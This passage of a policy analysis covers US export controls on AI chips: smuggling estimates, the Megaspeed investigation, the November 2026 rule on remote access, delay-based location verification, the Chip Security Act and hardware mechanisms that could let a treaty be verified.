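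The two ends of the range have very different policy implications. If all the chips were H100s, the low figure would be half of the 20,000-chip cluster Amazon announced, and the median would exceed the roughly 100,000 chips that made a cluster reportable under Executive Order 14110. However, chips scattered among many owners can't train one large model together.

Citing contracts, company filings and people with knowledge of the trade, the *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after the H20 restriction. At an assumed $50,000 a chip, that would be 20,000 chips, or 80,000 a year. The annual figure is within Grunewald and Fist's range, but it is extrapolated from a minimum for one unusual quarter, when Chinese buyers had just lost their main legal source. Criminal cases provide firmer evidence, but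 of a smaller amount. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million of chips that the defendants had exported or tried to export.

The largest known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China. No public figure exists for that share, but as an illustration, a quarter would be 60,000 chips at the same assumed price.

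The investigation has been slow. According to the government's chronology, reported by EconoTimes, the Commerce Department opened the case in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. The department was still investigating in November 2026 and had not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia. House Democrats wanted to know whether anyone had halted the inquiry at any point.

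There is no comparable estimate for rental. When BIS finally acted, it did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were renting (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*, 2026). Rental was legal, so nobody had to report it. In principle it should be easier to measure than smuggling, since the data centres have contracts and bills.

### The agency that has to check

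BIS is small for this work, with fewer than 600 staff to handle export controls on everything from machine tools to missile parts. Its budget stayed at about $191 million a year from 2023 to 2025, while it took on most of the chip rules. For 2026, the administration asked for about $303 million and Congress provided about $235 million. The reported deals with Megaspeed alone are worth about fifty times that. As recently as 2025, BIS had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia.

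In 2023, Grunewald and Aird proposed more funding, among other measures, and the government has partly followed that proposal. In *Mind the Gap*, Powers (2026) writes that the Commerce Department now stresses enforcement and talks less with industry. Talking less with industry may be harmful, because the newest rule depends heavily on companies checking their own customers.

### The rule of November 2026

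BIS released the replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS", according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. (Official documents now write "super intelligence" for "artificial intelligence", under an executive order on the subject.)

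The timing was also political. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. On 12 November a group of senators had urged the Commerce Department to act on remote access, smuggling and the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Officials had been working on the rule for more than a week, however, and The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported the same day that it was nearly finished.

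The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) addresses remote rental by controlling the chips instead of the service, and leaves the old definition of an export largely unchanged. A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Under American export law, "knowing" includes being aware that something is very likely.

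The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States that serve such customers, although Johnson describes it as covering data centres in the embargoed countries. If a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator must get the licence. The rule also covers foreign products that contain the chips, however small the American share of their value. BIS will decide applications case by case.

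"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. At 15,800 per chip, the threshold works out as

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips of the H100 or H200 type,

or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Morrison Foerster expect both the threshold and the method of adding up to be major subjects of industry comment.

With 760 H100s at 40% of their peak speed, a training run of 10^24 operations takes about 38 days, and one of 10^25, the EU's threshold, takes just over a year. A company renting just under the limit from one data centre therefore can't train a leading 2026 model in a useful time, but it could train a model like V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which impressed many people at the end of 2024. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a chip about as fast as the H100, which is equivalent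 to five months on 760 chips.

Computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, needs no licence if the data centre meets reporting and checking requirements. BIS considers these systems relatively harmless. The same chips can also train a language model, so an inspector would have to check what the chips are being used for as well as the chips themselves.

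Sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for a company are exempt if it or its parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports, which Stan says are monthly. The exemption applies only to this part of the rule. An American cloud company can therefore ship chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but the limit on renting them to Chinese customers still applies there.

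BIS presumes that an advanced processor from a foreign factory is a restricted AI chip unless the factory can show otherwise. The new rule gives the factory fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is based in a country to which exports need a licence. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model parameters, and restores the licence requirement for the additional countries covered in 2023.

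Most of the rule took effect when it was published in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal. Johnson writes that companies with pending or ongoing chip sales have 90 days to get licences, but the rule gives that period only to data centres that already serve the customers in question.

| Provision | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments to data centres above the rental threshold | 19 November 2026 |
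| Licences for shipments to the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| Repeal of most of the Diffusion Rule | 19 November 2026 |
| Some shipments already on their way | 30 days' grace, with conditions |
| Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold | Licence needed by 17 February 2027 |

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule. A data centre that misses the February deadline may "face future export restrictions", which could limit its supply of new chips, but the wording doesn't specify what happens to the chips it already has. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so the courts may have to settle the matter.

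China called the controls "economic coercion", but the other governments concerned reacted cautiously. Singapore said it was discussing the rule's scope with US authorities, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Malaysia pointed to the permits it introduced in July 2025 for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. The United States has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. On 20 November Trump went well beyond the rule, saying his administration was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", but he gave no details.

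### How much of each gap is closed

On paper, the rule closes most of the rental gap for large clusters abroad. It came five years and ten months after Khan's warning, and just over three years after BIS requested comments on rental in October 2023. But it may not cover the case Khan first described, in which a Chinese organisation sets up a company in the United States and rents from an American provider. The rule applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in a Texas data centre has undergone neither. The customer checks proposed in 2024 would have applied to that case.

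In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access directly. By March, Latham & Watkins was advising companies on the bill in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

Licence requirements are also weaker than they sound, because BIS may grant licences. It had already approved direct sales to China that, even if every chip was an H20, had a combined TPP at least 170 times the rental threshold. The rental rule matters most for chips newer than the H200, which Chinese companies could still rent but could not normally buy.

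Much more of the diversion gap remains. The new licence requirements came three years and one month after Grunewald and Aird had proposed them, and eighteen months after similar ones would have begun under the Diffusion Rule. They let BIS examine a buyer in Singapore or Malaysia before the chips leave. But they do nothing about chips already shipped, and diversion can move to a country that isn't on the list, as it could after 2023. BIS also can't tell from a licence where a chip is a year later. To find out, it needs either inspectors, of whom it has few, or chips that report their own location, which Congress has taken up in the Chip Security Act.

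## 2023–2026: verifying where chips are and what they are used for

To enforce its November 2026 rules, BIS has to know where chips are long after they are sold, who is using them and, in some cases, for what. Ansari points out that export controls depend on this knowledge but provide no way to get it. A law can require a company to report where its chips are, but somebody has to build a way to check the report.

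The way AI chips are traded makes them hard to track. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET explained to Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that American companies design most of the chips but factories abroad make them, so many never pass through US customs. A chip may then go through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. BIS relies on trade data, tips, intelligence, companies' own disclosures and occasional visits.

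US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to end up in China, according to Techzine's *US authorities trace AI servers with hidden trackers*, which relays a Reuters report. The trackers can produce evidence against a particular smuggler, but they aren't a practical way to monitor every exported chip for years.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification means checking by technical methods which country or site a chip is in. The best-developed proposal uses the time a signal takes to travel. Erich Grunewald described it in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, using a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a signal, and the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the delay. Since no signal travels faster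 than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = c × t ÷ 2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second, and t is the delay in seconds. The division by 2 is there because the signal travels both ways. For a reply after 10 milliseconds:

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in glass fibre travels at only about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km. The earlier, larger distance is a physical limit, while the 1,000 km figure assumes that the signal went through ordinary fibre all the way.

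A quick reply shows that a chip is near the landmark server, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away, because detours and slow equipment add delay. A reply after 60 milliseconds could come from 9,000 km away or from the next street. The landmarks therefore have to be fairly close to where the chips should be. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is roughly 1,900 km from it. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 12 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,800 km away and can't be in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, could reply in 3 milliseconds plus whatever the equipment adds. With several landmarks, each reply time sets a circle around its landmark, and the chip must be inside all of the circles.

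Satellite navigation would be more precise, but its signals are easier to fake. They also often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

CSET puts the accuracy of the delay method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, 20 miles corresponds to a delay of about a third of a millisecond. The method can therefore tell Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from its neighbour, or a site in Singapore from one just across the strait in Malaysia. It also can't show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company may still be renting one that is exactly where it should be.

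### What CSET found

The fullest assessment so far is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026. They compared five kinds of method: site visits by inspectors, owners mailing chips in, video inspections, inventory management software, and geolocation, which includes both satellite navigation and the delay method. Only site visits and the delay method met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

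To compare inspections with the delay method, they simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each would detect per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not detect more per dollar than the delay method in any scenario. Nobody knows how many chips are diverted, so a ranking that holds under so many assumptions is more convincing than one based on a single guess. But the ranking doesn't show whether the better method is worth its cost.

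CSET was cautious about the value of location verification. The three authors concluded that it would cost a "feasible but non-trivial" amount and would help enforcement by giving BIS leads on chips that aren't where they should be and by making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise thought it was impossible to know how much smuggling the extra expense would deter. The three authors also thought the method had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention.

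Their caution about cost contrasts with an earlier estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that had published Grunewald and Aird's study of smuggling. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from 2024, proposed a software-only version. IAPS thought it would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, which is under half a percent of BIS's budget for one year. The system that CSET recommends does considerably more, which probably explains much of the difference. An alert is only a lead, because a chip can also stop responding during a repair or a network fault. CSET therefore wants site visits as well as signals, but BIS has few people to make them.

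CSET also recommended letting companies choose their own method at first. After a trial period, BIS could require the best one. CSET said a single body should know where every chip is meant to be, even after the chip has changed hands several times. It wanted a third party certified by BIS to operate the servers, because a chip company that ran them would be checking on its own customers.

### The Chip Security Act

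Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version, which followed a week later. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required advanced AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

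That same year, a White House official confirmed that the administration was discussing both software and physical tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*. Huizenga also drafted an amendment to add the act to the 2025 defence bill (Huizenga, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*), but the measure did not become law that year.

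The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. It defines a security mechanism broadly as software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. The Commerce Department would decide which kinds to accept, and the revision gives it much longer deadlines. The deadlines below come from *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a critic who has no legal training but quotes the text at length. The last column assumes that the committee's version becomes law in December 2026.

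| Step | Bill of May 2025 | Committee text of March 2026 | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms for newly exported chips | Mandatory if judged appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

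Rehman thought these periods were far too long and urged Americans to press the department to act sooner. The text specifies only "periodic" inspections, but Rehman wanted them to be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are.

Most other critics thought the bill asked for too much. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him otherwise in technical discussions, though never in writing. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions about his account.

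Nvidia's later announcement supports Foster. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its free tracking software, Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software uses server data and signal delays to assess whether chips are in an authorised place, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

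Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 chips, so calling it "untested" no longer seems fair. That is still fewer than the 140,000 chips that Grunewald and Fist estimate, as a median, were smuggled in 2024 alone. Voltgrid News reports that Nvidia has given no start date and hasn't said what happens to a company that declines. The software depends on signed reports from the chips, which Nvidia reportedly supports only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, its two newest generations. However, the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* says that delay-based checks have been demonstrated on the older H100. Whether a law can cover chips already installed abroad depends a good deal on how well the method works on older chips.

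The arrangement also differs from what CSET recommended. Nvidia supplies the software, and its customers use it to prove to BIS that they comply, with no independent operator in between.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, from May 2025, makes a different objection, which better engineering doesn't remove. A chip in a server in Singapore might be running services for an American company or be part of a training cluster that an intermediary with Chinese ties controls, and its location is the same in both cases. This is a good reason not to expect location verification to police rental. It is a weaker objection to the bill, which is mainly about smuggling, where officials need to know a chip's location.

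Nvidia has also campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A kill switch would let somebody disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it from working outside a set area. In reply, CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" such features. But the clause it quotes says only that the act may not be read as requiring them, which doesn't ban them. Its stronger reply is that the bill accepts site audits, so a data centre with no internet connection could comply without sending any signals (CAIS Action Fund).

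### Into the defence bill

Supporters then attached the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. An amendment dated June 2026 (Huizenga, 2026) would start the assessment of mechanisms on the day of enactment. The assessment would look for ways to tell whether a chip had been "illegally diverted or accessed", and the word "accessed" seems to extend it to remote use.

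By mid-July the Senate's version was expected to include the act and two related bills, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Banks's website. Beijing denounced all three as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The three bills cover different parts of the problem:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it now includes language on remote access.
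- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and its Japanese competitor Tokyo Electron, after giving partner countries 150 days to bring their own rules into line.

The MATCH Act targets the same machines that Khan and Flynn wanted controls on in 2020. It would also pressure the allies whose agreement Khan considered so important.

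Nvidia helped get an earlier chip measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from the defence bill in 2025, but a year later the company was in a much weaker position. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) links Congress's new interest in chip legislation to the scandal over Jensen Huang, who had by then returned as chief executive. On 3 December Huang acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

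The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, publicly backed the three bills for the first time that day (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval needed to add them to the package (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. As of 4 December, the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law, but the final text was still to come and the deadlines in the committee's version could change.

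### Mechanisms built into the hardware

A chip that proves its identity to a landmark server is a simple example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to a chip that helps somebody oversee or control its use. In April 2026 Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, sorted 20 of the many mechanisms researchers have proposed by purpose. Monitoring mechanisms show what people are using computing power for. Verification mechanisms prove claims, such as a company's account of how it trained a model. Enforcement mechanisms limit what a chip can do, for example by stopping it after a set number of operations.

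Ansari then graded each mechanism for feasibility on a scale of four:

- **Currently deployable:** working systems or prototypes exist.
- **Near-term:** the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D:** it is technically plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- **Speculative:** it is a concept with no clear way to build it.

Where sources disagreed, the grade follows the more pessimistic one. Grades vary widely even among mechanisms that share a single purpose, such as monitoring. Several of the monitoring mechanisms are "hardware-level" only in a loose sense, since they rely on records or electricity meters and don't change the chip.

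| Monitoring mechanism | Grade | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Companies already collect them, but each has only its own |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Currently deployable where the cloud company cooperates, otherwise near-term | 95% accuracy on ten model designs |
| Identity checks on large customers | Near-term | Simple for one company, hard to coordinate among many |
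| Measuring a site's electricity use | Currently deployable for finding large clusters, near-term for identifying AI | No published rate of false alarms |
| Counting operations on the chip itself | Requires R&D | No working prototype |

Even at 95% accuracy, the software would raise many false alarms if training is rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of 1,000 large computing jobs are AI training and that the software classifies 95% of each kind of job correctly. It would flag about 48 of the training jobs, but also 5% of the other 950, or about 48 more, so half of its alerts would be wrong. Training would be much more common than this in a data centre full of AI chips.

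Counting operations on the chip would be the most direct way to apply a compute threshold, because it wouldn't depend on the developer's figures. One design gives each chip a usage allowance that runs down as it works. An H100 at 40% of its peak speed would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days. A training run of 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, would need the full allowances of 10,000 such chips, so whoever issued the allowances would know somebody was planning a very large run.

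The extra circuitry would be small. The design uses 10,000 security blocks of up to 40,000 transistors each, on a chip with 80 billion:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Another design puts a "guarantee processor" in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip to inspect all instructions and data going in or out. Nobody has established how much this would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to adapt the H100's existing counters. Engineers designed those to find faults, so Ansari considers them suitable mainly for domestic rules where the data centre is cooperating.

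Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features fully, and another 4 years to get them into enough of the world's chips. If they started in December 2026, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Researchers have also worked on how to verify a chip's identity. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel recognised individual chips by characteristics of their hardware, without relying on a stored cryptographic key. They matched up to 100% of chips correctly, though only in small tests.

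Ansari complains that most of the literature on these mechanisms lacks technical detail. Policy researchers, lawyers and political scientists wrote nearly all of it, and they refer to metering or kill switches without working out whether anyone could build them, how much they would cost, how soon they could be ready, or what kind of opponent they could withstand. Specialists in hardware security rarely write about AI governance. Heim had described the same shortage of engineers in 2023, and the field's growth since then had apparently not ended it. CSET's simulations of cost, published five months after Ansari's paper, are the kind of work that was missing. Ansari based the grades on existing literature rather than tests, so they can't be much more reliable than the papers reviewed.

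### What an agreement between the US and China would need

To enforce export controls, BIS needs to know where American-designed chips are abroad and, since November 2026, whether Chinese companies are renting them. A treaty that limited AI development would have to cover every advanced chip in the United States and China and what it was computing. The Chip Security Act deals with exports, so it would not help China monitor data centres in Texas or help the United States monitor chips that Chinese companies design and make at home.

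Take a treaty that barred training runs above 10^26 operations. Each government would want to know at least three things about the other:

1. How many advanced chips does it have, and where are they?
2. What are its large clusters computing? A hundred thousand H100s could finish a forbidden run in about a month, or spend that month answering users' questions.
3. Does it have clusters that it hasn't declared?

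Existing methods help most with the last of these. Inspectors can roughly estimate a large cluster's computing power from its electricity use, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Training spread over many sites would be harder to detect.

The second question is the hardest, and each government would want an answer without revealing its companies' models and data. Ansari finds that a treaty would depend most on metering inside the chip, cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, and enforcement built into the hardware, which are among the least mature of the 20 mechanisms. Developing and spreading them may also take about as long as the small group of chipmakers stays dominant. Once many more factories can make advanced chips, getting a new feature into all of those chips becomes much harder.

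Ansari argues for a more modest standard than tamper-proof hardware. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relies on making tampering visible, and the same could be enough for chips. That makes sense for a treaty, since a government that learns of a violation in time can still respond. Dafoe had counted easy verification among the conditions that make cooperation likely, and in 2018 he thought AI looked unpromising in that respect. Proposals have become more detailed since then, including Belfield's for a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But in April 2026 Ansari still described international proposals as conceptual or in early negotiation.

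The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip that leaves the United States. This would be useful and needs no new technology. Rehman wanted the record to be compulsory, partly because inspectors under a later treaty could use it. Keeping it from the start would be much easier than reconstructing it years later, after the chips had changed hands several times.
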